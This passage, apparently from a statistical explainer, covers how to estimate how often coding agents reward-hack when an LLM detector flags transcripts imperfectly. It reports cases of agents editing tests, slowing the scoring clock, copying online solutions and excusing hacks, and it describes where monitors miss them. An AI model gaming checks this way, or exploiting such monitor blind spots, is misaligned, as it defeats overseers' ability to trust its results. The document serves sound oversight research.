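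The uncorrected 23.75% was close only because the 28 missed hacks happened to nearly balance the 21 false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true share at which the two errors cancel. For this detector, that share is 20%. The raw count is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above. The detector would flag 8.75% of passes from an agent that hacks 5% of them, and 50% from an agent that hacks 60%. Comparing raw flag rates would therefore shrink the real gap between these agents from 55 points to about 41.

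### How precise is the corrected rate?

In practice nobody knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, a group of runs that have both trusted labels and detector verdicts. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in this setting is

variance = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

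where *f* is the flagged share among *n* passes, *h* is the corrected hacked share, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ known hacks and *m*₀ known honest runs. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the flag count, the specificity and the sensitivity.

With 50 known hacks and 50 known honest runs, the terms are 0.00032, 0.00053 and 0.00020. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives 0.00188, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the hacked share is about 16.5% to 33.5%, which puts the honest pass rate between 47% and 58%, before allowing for uncertainty in the pass rate.

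Half of that variance comes from the specificity, because most passes are honest and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Running the agent on more tasks helps only a little, since the standard error would still be 3.6 points with an unlimited number of passes. With 200 known runs of each kind and the original 560 passes, it would fall to 3.0 points.

The evaluator can also choose a better split between known honest runs and known hacks. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule, which here gives about 62 honest runs and 38 hacks in a calibration set of 100. This split lowers the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. For an agent that hacks only 5% of its passes, the rule gives 84 honest runs and 16 hacks, and the standard error falls from 4.2 points to 3.5.

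The simple interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can be too narrow when the calibration set is small. For example, a detector that makes no mistakes on 20 honest runs would appear to have perfect specificity with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, and about two of each to the detector's verdicts on the other runs. In 10,000 simulated evaluations, their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw count almost never did, except where the errors cancelled out. In the example, the adjustment changes the interval to about 14% to 33%.

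Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether hacking exceeds some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the share of passes the detector should flag at that limit. If the limit is 10% of passes hacked, the example's detector should flag 5% + 0.75 × 10%, or 12.5%. The observed 23.75% is far above that, although a proper test also has to allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

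An evaluator who ignored the detector and had people read 100 randomly chosen passes would also get a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the correction adds no precision here. Lee and colleagues find that this is often the case. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat direct reading with the same number of labels, even if the detector can check unlimited runs. The seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot answers all fell short, though a weaker model was good enough on an easier benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when people label a random sample, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. The correction therefore makes most sense when the known runs cost less than human reading.

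### Known runs from the task mix

A mixed set of tasks can provide such runs without anyone having to read a transcript. The detector's estimated sensitivity is the share of passes on impossible tasks that it flags, and its estimated specificity is the share of passes on unhackable tasks that it doesn't flag. If the detector flags six of the 118 unhackable passes in the example, its estimated specificity is 112 / 118, or about 95%. If the same agent also passes 50 impossible tasks and the detector flags 40 of those passes, the detector's estimated sensitivity is 80%.

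These calibration runs contain a very different share of hacks from the runs the evaluator wants to measure. That doesn't bias the Rogan-Gladen correction, because sensitivity is measured only on hacks and specificity only on honest runs. The difference would bias a method that relied on the share of flags that are correct. In the example, 84% of the flags are real hacks, but if the agent hacked only 5% of its passes, the same detector's flags would be right 46% of the time. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set. Of the methods they compared, which included prediction-powered inference, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

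The correction requires the detector to make each kind of mistake at the same rate on the calibration runs as on the runs being measured. Impossible tasks can't fully establish this because they yield no copied fixes, and a detector might be excellent at spotting edited tests but poor at spotting copied fixes.

Another problem is that a flag on an unhackable task may be correct. A strengthened check stops hacks from succeeding, but an agent may still try one, find that it doesn't work, and then solve the task honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues also ran their detectors on agents that had passed ordinary benchmark tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them, so they treat the share of ordinary runs flagged as only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

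Checking for this in the example means reading only six flagged transcripts. Suppose it happened in three of them. On a hackable task, those three attempts might well have succeeded, and the flags would have been correct. Excluding the three runs leaves three false alarms in 115 honest runs, so the specificity is 97.4% and the corrected hacked share rises from 25% to about 27%.

Failed attempts can also be easy to overlook when building the labels. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding transcripts from a small model whose instructions encouraged shortcuts. They gave each transcript one label for whether the agent took a shortcut and another for whether the shortcut made the code pass the visible tests while it still failed hidden ones. At first they checked for shortcuts only in runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit then found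 many failed attempts among the other runs, and fuller checking added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. An evaluator has to decide which label the detector should match. Estimating the hack attempt rate requires a detector calibrated on attempts, over all runs. For the hacked share, an honest solution that follows a failed hack counts as honest, so flagging it is a false alarm.

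When agents rarely hack, there are few known hacks to test a detector on. GPT-5's 2.9% pass rate on one version of the *ImpossibleBench* programming problems amounts to three hacks, too few to estimate a detector's sensitivity with much precision. Looser instructions produce many more hacks, but an agent told to pass the tests may cheat more openly than one told to respect them, which would make the detector look more sensitive than it is.

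### How good are current detectors?

METR had been using language models to look for cheating in its own evaluations, but had no set of known cases to test them on. In 2025 it released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 runs in which an agent hacked without any prompting, and 1,014 runs that people had confirmed were harmless. The detectors were general-purpose language models that read each transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR set the threshold so that the detectors would flag 5% of harmless runs, about as many as its staff could check by hand. At that setting the best detectors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs, and 87% of the reward hacks.

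That 87% is uncertain. Even if the test used all 103 hacks, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 79% to 92%. METR also found many of the hacks through suspicious scores and searches for words such as "exploit" and "hack", so the collection may lean towards obvious cases. Yet the detectors missed some obvious hacks too. One agent, told to make a program run faster, instead made the clock that the scoring script would read run a thousand times too slowly, and described the trick in a code comment. The detector, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a hacking score of 0 and credited it with "valid algorithmic optimizations".

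*ImpossibleBench* provides far more known hacks, with 193 on short programming problems and 2,371 on tasks in real software repositories. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as detectors. The detectors caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks, where Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4. In some of the missed hacks, the agent had given a plausible excuse. In one task, an agent had to replace two outdated settings in Django's database code, but the altered test required the old setting to take priority over the new one. The agent complied and called it "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

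These differences strongly affect the estimate. In the table, only the sensitivity changes, while the flagged share stays at 23.75% and the specificity at 0.95.

| Sensitivity | Corrected hacked share | Hacks among the 560 passes | Honest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 23% | 128 | 54% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 140 | 52.5% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 175 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 233 | 41% |
| 0.42 | 51% | 284 | 35% |

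If an evaluator applied the 87% detection rate from MALT to repository tasks, where the detector catches half of the hacks, they would report a hacked share of 23% instead of 42%.

Newer detectors show a similar pattern. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) brought eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 responses from six of them. Each model gave a probability of reward hacking, and anything above 50% counted as a flag. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the honest responses, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. Five of the models covered all six datasets. The strongest four of these had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, than on the other four datasets. The datasets also differ in their tasks, kinds of hacks and label quality, so length and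 tool use may not explain the whole gap. But coding agents produce long transcripts with tool use, and a detector's average over easier material is a poor guide to its sensitivity on such transcripts.

Small changes to the set-up can also affect a detector's performance. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning from the transcripts, one detector got better at ranking hacks above honest runs and another got worse. A measured sensitivity therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, threshold and transcript format, and an evaluator who changes any of these should measure it again.

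### When the correction fails

Rare hacks are hard to measure because false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs when the instructions didn't encourage them. On those runs, the example's detector would catch about 29 of the 36 shortcuts and wrongly flag about 198 honest runs. The formula can subtract the expected false alarms, but if the specificity is estimated from only 50 known honest runs, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, more than four times the rate itself. Even if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be about half a point.

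*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. If that share is one in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, among other triggers. By that rule, the example's figure needs correcting, because the 5% false-alarm rate is about a fifth of the measured 23.75%.

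One remedy is to correct only within a group where real cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for pregnancies, which appeared in roughly one report in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports flagged by an earlier screening step, 78% of which were real cases. An evaluator of coding agents could do the same with runs whose logs show an edited test file or a download from the project's website. The estimate would cover only those runs, so the evaluator would need another way to look for hacks among the rest.

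The formula can also return a negative number. If the detector flagged only 20 of the 560 passes, the flagged share would be 3.6%, less than the 5% expected from false alarms alone, and the corrected share would be −1.9%. A common response is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper raised the same point. But zero can be misleading without an interval. With 50 known runs of each kind, the data in this example would be compatible with a hacked share of up to about 6.5%. Replacing negative values with zero also raises an average over many agents, because overestimates stay as they are. If the estimates keep coming out negative, the detector probably raises fewer false alarms on these runs than on the calibration set.

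That study computed its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, redrawing the detector's sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions, and applying the formula each time. Comparisons from the same paper tend to resemble each other, and resampling papers instead of single comparisons accounts for this. An evaluator who runs an agent several times on each task should resample tasks for the same reason.

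If a detector flags nothing, the formula's corrected share can't be above zero, whatever the sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automated gate meant to catch bad conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying language model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate ignored the notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Running a few known hacks through the whole system would have exposed such a fault.

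The same study shows how unstable the correction becomes when sensitivity is low. If a detector flags 10% of cases and catches only a fifth of the real ones, the corrected share is 50% if specificity is perfect and 33% if it is 0.95. The study presents these figures as rough illustrations, partly because it measured sensitivity per type of defect and the formula needs it per conversational turn. A similar mismatch can occur in coding evaluations when a detector is measured on single commands and the result is applied to whole runs.

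The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. A detector that flags 30% of hacks and 30% of honest runs will flag 30% of all runs, however many are hacks. The formula's denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is then zero. Any error in the flagged share is multiplied by 1/*J*. In the example *J* is 0.75, so an error of one point becomes 1.3 points. If *J* were 0.1, it would become ten. If *J* is negative, the detector flags honest runs more readily than hacks, and the formula doesn't apply as intended. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists a positive *J* as an assumption of the method and proposes constrained maximum likelihood as an alternative. But no formula can extract much information from a detector that barely distinguishes hacks from honest runs.

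### Can several agents share one calibration set?

Evaluators comparing agents can measure the detector's error rates on one agent and reuse them for the others only if the detector has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two agents both hack 25% of their passes, and the detector catches 80% of the first agent's hacks but only 50% of the second's. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the detector flags 23.75% of the first agent's passes and 16.25% of the second's. Corrected with the first agent's error rates, the second agent appears to hack only 15% of the time, because its hacks are harder to detect.

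Agents differ in ways that could produce this. On one version of the *ImpossibleBench* repository tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, which leaves a clear record. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as an object that compares as equal to any value the test expects, or a function that counts its calls so that it can return different outputs for the same input.

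Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how badly shared calibration can go wrong. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions with known answers, and two other models judged whether their answers were right. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Mistral Large was the judge, its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind, so the whole interval pointed to the wrong model as the better one. Calibrating on each model separately gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

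Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model, and the difference in *J* between models, before using one calibration set for several models. This requires some labels from every model, so sharing saves less labeling than hoped. The task mix reduces this labeling work for coding agents, because each agent's passes on impossible and unhackable tasks can calibrate the detector for that agent, provided the agent passes enough of them. Fiedler also asks evaluators to publish the sensitivity, specificity and *J* with their intervals, to state whether models shared a calibration set, and to weaken their claims when *J* is low.

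Shared calibration can mislead even when a comparison passes this check. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero under both judges, and the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. But with Mistral Large as the judge, shared calibration estimated that Gemma 3 was 8.9 points less accurate than the other model, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6 points. When two agents hack at nearly the same rate, even a small difference in how accurately the detector classifies them can determine which one appears to hack more.

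## Which runs should people check?

People can read only a fraction of an agent's transcripts, and they usually read the ones that a detector flagged, as in *EvilGenie*. In the worked example, the detector flags 133 of the 560 passes on hackable tasks. Reviewers who read all 133 would confirm 112 hacks and dismiss 21 false alarms. They would report a hacked share of 112 / 560, or 20%, when the true share is 25%, because the other 28 hacks are among the 427 passes they didn't read. They would also report an honest pass rate of 56% instead of 52.5%.

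If people review only flagged runs, the hacking rate they measure is the true rate multiplied by the detector's sensitivity. If the detector caught only half of the hacks, they would measure a true rate of 25% as 12.5%. So an agent whose hacks are hard to spot seems to hack less than one that hacks equally often but more obviously.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described it in 1983 for diagnostic tests, where doctors often order the definitive procedure only for patients whose first test was positive. The bias also distorts estimates of the detector's accuracy. Suppose reviewers read all 133 flagged passes and a random one in seven of the unflagged ones, which adds 61 passes, including 4 hacks. Among the runs they read, the detector caught 112 of 116 hacks, an apparent sensitivity of 97%, when the true figure is 80%. It left 57 of 78 honest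 runs unflagged, an apparent specificity of 73%, when the true figure is 95%.

Begg and Greenes's correction counts each reviewed unflagged run seven times, because each one represents itself and six runs that nobody read. That turns 4 missed hacks into 28 and 57 honest runs into 399, which corrects both error rates. The correction assumes that the chance of review depended only on whether the detector flagged the run. If reviewers had picked unflagged runs that looked odd, multiplying by seven would overestimate the number of missed hacks.

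### Sampling the unflagged runs

The same weighting gives the hacked share directly, without any estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Statisticians call the design two-phase sampling. A cheap, fallible method classifies every item, and an expensive, trusted method then classifies a random subsample. Aaron Tenenbein worked out the theory for yes-or-no data in 1970. An evaluator of coding agents can draw one random sample from the flagged runs and another from the unflagged runs, and weight each result by the size of its group:

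hacked share = *W*<sub>F</sub> × *p*<sub>F</sub> + *W*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>U</sub>

*W*<sub>F</sub> and *W*<sub>U</sub> are the shares of passes that the detector flagged and left unflagged, and *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>U</sub> are the shares of the flagged and unflagged samples that reviewers identify as hacks. With the example's true values, the estimate *W*<sub>F</sub>*p*<sub>F</sub> + *W*<sub>U</sub>*p*<sub>U</sub> is 0.2375 × 0.842 + 0.7625 × 0.066 = 0.25. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

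The evaluator still has to decide how many runs to read from each group. Each group adds *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the variance, where *n* is the number of reviews in that group. Writing *A* for *W*<sub>F</sub>√(*p*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>F</sub>)) and *B* for the same quantity in the unflagged group gives

variance = *A*²/*n*<sub>F</sub> + *B*²/*n*<sub>U</sub>

Moving one review from the unflagged group to the flagged group lowers the first term by about *A*²/*n*<sub>F</sub>² and raises the second by about *B*²/*n*<sub>U</sub>². The variance is smallest when these changes are equal, which happens when *n*<sub>F</sub>/*n*<sub>U</sub> = *A*/*B*. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example, *A* is 0.087 and *B* is 0.189, so if all reviews take equal effort, about 31 of every 100 should go to flagged runs and 69 to unflagged ones.

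The unflagged runs get more reviews because there are more than three times as many of them, even though the detector is usually right about each one. The standard error is (*A* + *B*)/√100, or about 2.8 percentage points. A simple random audit of 100 passes that ignored the detector would have a standard error of 4.3 points, and it would take nearly 250 such reviews to reach 2.8. (These figures ignore the fact that there are only 560 passes to draw from. Allowing for that, and treating the 560 as a sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about, gives 3.1 points against 4.3.)

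*A* and *B* depend on the rates that the audit is supposed to find out, which seems circular. But their ratio simplifies to

*A*/*B* = √[ *Se*(1 − *Sp*) / ((1 − *Se*) × *Sp*) ]

where *Se* and *Sp* are the detector's sensitivity and specificity. The hacked share cancels out, so with this detector the 31–69 split is best whether the agent hacks 5% of its passes or 60%. If the sensitivity were only 0.50, the best split would be 19 flagged and 81 unflagged. A detector that misses more hacks calls for more reading among the runs it didn't flag. The exact numbers aren't critical, since an even split in the original example would give a standard error of 2.9 points.

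Flagged runs may also be quicker to review. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, recommends having the detector list suspicious messages by number so that a reviewer can go straight to them. A reviewer of an unflagged run has no such list. When review times differ, the rule divides each group's share by the square root of the time one review takes. If an unflagged run takes four times as long as a flagged one, the split becomes 48 to 52.

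A sample can still miss rare hacks. For an agent that hacks 5% of its passes, only about 1% of the unflagged passes would be hacks, and a sample of 69 would contain none nearly half the time. CAISI similarly warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. When the sample contains no hacks, the usual formula gives a rate of zero for the unflagged group, with no uncertainty. But finding none in 69 is compatible with a rate of up to about 4%, which in the example would be 18 hacks. An evaluator who finds no hacks in the unflagged sample should report that upper limit.

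### Correcting the detector's average

Sometimes the evaluator already has a plain random audit, drawn without regard to the flags. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such an audit with the detector's verdicts on all the runs:

hacked share = flagged share of all passes + average of (trusted label − flag) over the audited passes

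The label and the flag are both 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest run, so a missed hack adds 1 to the sum of errors and a false alarm subtracts 1. If 100 random audits reveal 5 missed hacks and 4 false alarms, the average error is +0.01, which raises the estimate from 23.75% to 24.75%.

The precision depends on how often the detector and the reviewer disagree. In the example they disagree on 49 of the 560 passes, and the standard error with 100 audits is about 3.0 points. But PPI gives every flag full weight, which is a mistake when most flags are false. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the detector's contribution by a number λ:

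hacked share = hacked share of the audited passes + λ × (flagged share of all passes − flagged share of the audited passes)

If the audit happened to include too many flagged runs, the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value here is the share of flagged runs that are hacked minus the share of unflagged runs that are hacked, 0.84 − 0.07, or about 0.78. This value reduces the standard error to 2.8 points.

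The table compares the methods at two hacked shares, the example's and a much lower one. In both cases, the evaluator has the example detector's verdicts on all the passes and 100 human reviews.

| Method | Standard error if 25% of passes are hacked | Standard error if 5% are hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit, ignoring the detector | 4.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Random audit, with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
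| Random audit, with PPI | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Random audit, with PPI++ | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged runs, Neyman allocation | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

At 5%, PPI does worse than ignoring the detector, because the false alarms add more noise than the correct flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by lowering λ to about 0.45. Sampling the two groups separately works better still, since it guarantees that reviewers see enough flagged runs. The figures in the right-hand column are rough, because 100 reviews would include only a few hacks.

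PPI does better than the Rogan-Gladen correction in both columns, as the proof by Chen and colleagues implies for random audits. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ matches the best precision any method can get from a random audit without further assumptions. Rogan-Gladen can still do better when impossible and unhackable tasks supply known runs that nobody has to read. With 200 known runs of each kind, its standard error on these 560 passes would be 1.8 points. But this assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates on the known runs as on the rest. A random audit avoids that assumption because it measures errors on the runs being evaluated. An evaluator who can do both can compare the estimates, and a large difference would suggest that the known runs are unlike the others.

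### Giving every run a chance of review

In all of these estimates, each reviewed run stands for others like it. With 31 reviews among 133 flagged passes, each reviewed run stands for about 4.3 passes, and with 69 among 427, about 6.2. In general, a run that had a probability π of being reviewed counts 1/π times. A run that had no chance of review has no such weight, and reweighting the other runs can't make up for its absence. An unknown chance is nearly as bad, because the evaluator can't tell what weight to use.

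Runs don't all need the same chance of being checked. In Pinterest's system, Dobi and colleagues pick posts for labelling with a probability that rises with the product of a risk score from another model and the number of times people saw the post. They add a small constant to the score so that posts with the lowest score can still be picked. New posts without a score get the day's median. The score only affects which posts the system labels, and the weights correct for the unequal chances, so a worse scoring model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

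An evaluator could do the same with a detector that gives suspicion scores from 0 to 10. With a constant of 0.5 added to each score, a run that scores 9 is 19 times as likely to be reviewed as a run that scores 0, and counts one nineteenth as much in the estimate. Without the constant, nobody would review a run that scored 0. In METR's MALT collection, one detector gave a 0 to an agent that had slowed down the clock its scoring script relied on.

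But the constant shouldn't be tiny. If 99 reviewed runs each have a weight of 1 and one unlucky draw has a weight of 100, that one run largely determines the result. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 4, so the 100 reviews are roughly as informative as 4 equally weighted ones.

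### Two searches that found different hacks

Evaluators who didn't draw random samples sometimes have two separate searches to compare. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes two ways of finding suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, staff looked at runs with implausibly high scores. That doesn't work on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks on which many runs just pass or fail, so METR had a language model read those runs and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people checked the flagged runs.

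METR compared the two methods on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three real hacks and the language model found four. Two hacks appeared in both sets, so METR knew of five in all.

Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake, a method called capture-recapture. They mark the fish in one catch and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. The language model found two of the three hacks that the score search had found. If it also found two thirds of all the hacks, and it found four, then there are six in total (3 × 4 / 2), including only one that neither search found.

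Three hacks are far too few to measure a detection rate. Finding two out of three is compatible with any rate from about 9% to 99%, so the total number of hacks could be anywhere from five to more than 40.

The estimate also assumes that the two searches err independently, meaning that the language model was as likely to catch a hack that the score search missed as one that it found. This is doubtful, because a failed hack doesn't produce a high score. After METR found hacks by o3 among the high-scoring runs of three groups of RE-Bench tasks, its staff read every o3 run in those groups. They found far more hacks, because many attempts had failed and so could not have been found by the score search.

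Suppose the two hacks that only the language model found were failed attempts, and that it catches one in five of those. Then there were ten failed attempts, and at least 13 hacks in all. The estimate of six would also be too low if some hacks were blatant enough for both searches to catch and others subtle enough for both to miss. But if the language model was good at finding failed attempts and poor at finding successful ones, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high. Two searches alone can't show which of these is true, because the overlap doesn't show what both missed.

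A third search helps a little, since the evaluator can check whether the first two agree on the hacks it found more often than they would if they were independent. For the later MALT collection, METR combined score and keyword searches with manual review of 2,690 transcripts. Reading a random sample of the runs that neither search flagged is a more direct test. The unflagged runs become a third group in a two-phase sample, and the evaluator no longer has to assume independence.

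METR tried something close to this on a small scale. It gave OpenAI a classifier to run on the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 random cases from the rest. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that the classifier was finding real reasoning about reward hacking. But 10 random cases are too few to tell much about what it missed. Even if none of them had contained hacking, the rate among the other 2,737 could have been as high as a quarter.

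Differences in how thoroughly people search for hacking can also look like differences in how often models hack. METR reported that o3 hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. One reason METR suggests is that agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But some of the difference may come from how staff checked the runs. They read every run in the three worst-affected groups of RE-Bench tasks, while on HCAST they read only what the language model had reported.

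### Three audits of Cybench

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must break into a program or decode a file to recover a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and many of their solutions are online. Three groups have looked for cheating on it, and their headline figures are 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, reported the lowest figure. Stein, Brown and colleagues reported the middle one in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026). They used Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts and has an AI agent search the groups for violations. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues reported the highest in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode.

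| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases counted | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Published rate | 0.3% of all runs | 3.4% of 464 passes | 37.1% of 210 passes |
| Rate over all runs | 0.3% | Unknown | 15.4% of 506 |
| Models | 2025 and earlier | 19 models, from public transcripts | 22 models, mostly newer |
| Tasks | All 40 | All 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Route to the web | Ordinary command-line and Python tools | Varied with the public runs | Dedicated search and page-reading tools |
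| What counts as a case | Solving the challenge with an online answer | Mostly use of a published solution or answer | Any sign of cheating in a passing run |

Dreadnode's rate is about 50 times CAISI's when both use the same denominator, compared with more than 120 times based on the published percentages. CAISI divided by all its runs, including failures, and on that basis Dreadnode's rate is 78 / 506, or 15.4%. Stein and colleagues say that cheating was about four times as prevalent as earlier work had estimated, but that figure comes from comparing 16 cases with 4 in collections of different sizes, so it isn't a ratio of rates.

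The studies also counted different things. Meerkat's search produced 36 suspicious passes. On inspection, 16 were successful uses of a published solution, 11 were failed attempts to cheat followed by an honest solution, and 9 were legitimate. Adding the 11 failed attempts would raise the rate from 3.4% to 5.8%. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the challenge by name, even if the search found nothing useful. Their 37.1% is therefore closer to the share of passes that included an attempt to cheat than to the share obtained by cheating. They say their figures are higher partly because they count failed attempts, but failed runs can affect only their hack attempt rate, which was 33.0%, and not a share of passes.

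Differences between models explain an unknown part of the gap. CAISI found successful cheating by o3 and GPT-5, which it describes as more recent and more capable, but by none of nine other models. In Dreadnode's study, GPT-5.4 cheated in 8 of its 10 passes and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 19, so a different selection of models could easily have changed the average. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was in both studies, and neither found it cheating successfully. This is only weak evidence that newer models cheat more, because the model passed none of Dreadnode's 23 tasks when it had no instruction about cheating, so it could not have had a cheated pass.

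Web access probably matters a lot. CAISI found that its agents reached online solutions through the command line or Python. Dreadnode gave every agent a search tool, and 161 of the 167 runs in which agents tried to cheat involved web search. The other six make up 1.2% of all runs. Removing web access might not lower the rate to 1.2%, since agents might look elsewhere for the answer. When Dreadnode warned agents in the instructions that cheating would mean automatic failure, runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched their own sandbox for the answer rose from 15 to 20.

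Instructions also had a large effect. The share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% with no instruction to 14.7% with a plain one and 5.9% with the threat. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that standing warnings in other groups' evaluations may have suppressed cheating there. Such warnings can't explain the gap with CAISI, which says its own Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up answers.

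Audit effort is the hardest factor to isolate. CAISI searched its logs with a language-model tool, had people confirm the successful cases, and described 0.3% as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their own judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, and their transcripts averaged 111. They added a program that searched every transcript for commands and search terms that suggest cheating, had the judge re-evaluate runs where the two disagreed, and had people settle the remaining disagreements. The program would have caught cases that a judge alone would miss, so some of the difference is probably real cheating that the earlier audits missed. But people normally didn't review runs that neither the judge nor the program flagged, and nobody has measured how many hacks remain among them.

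It would also help if Dreadnode ran its own audit on the 464 passes that Stein and colleagues used, which is possible because they came from a public collection. The models, tasks and web access would be the same, so any difference from the 16 cases would come from the definition of cheating and the effort put into the audit. If Dreadnode then counted only successful uses of a published solution, any remaining difference would come from the effort.

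### When reviewers disagree

All the calculations above treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth, but careful reviewers disagree about some runs. METR found that agents on one programming-contest task often wrongly assumed that the answers were in their files and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether the agents were cheating.

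Luo and colleagues' September 2026 study of unearned passes shows how much can depend on such decisions. They audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program first marked possible exploits, and a language model then judged every run, marked or not, which avoids verification bias from the marking. A second model challenged each verdict, looking for violations in runs the first had accepted and testing the evidence against runs it had rejected. Where the two disagreed, a third model decided. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

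To check the system, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them (87%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. The same researcher was harsher in all five disagreements.

Each reviewer's count of legitimate passes can be worked out from the published figures. The milder reviewer accepted five passes that the harsher one rejected, and the reverse never happened. With a kappa of 0.25, they must have agreed on either just one unearned pass or just one legitimate pass. In three other cases, both judged the pass unearned but disagreed about which kind it was, which leaves just one agreed legitimate pass. The milder reviewer therefore accepted six of the 39 passes as legitimate, and the harsher one accepted only one of those six.

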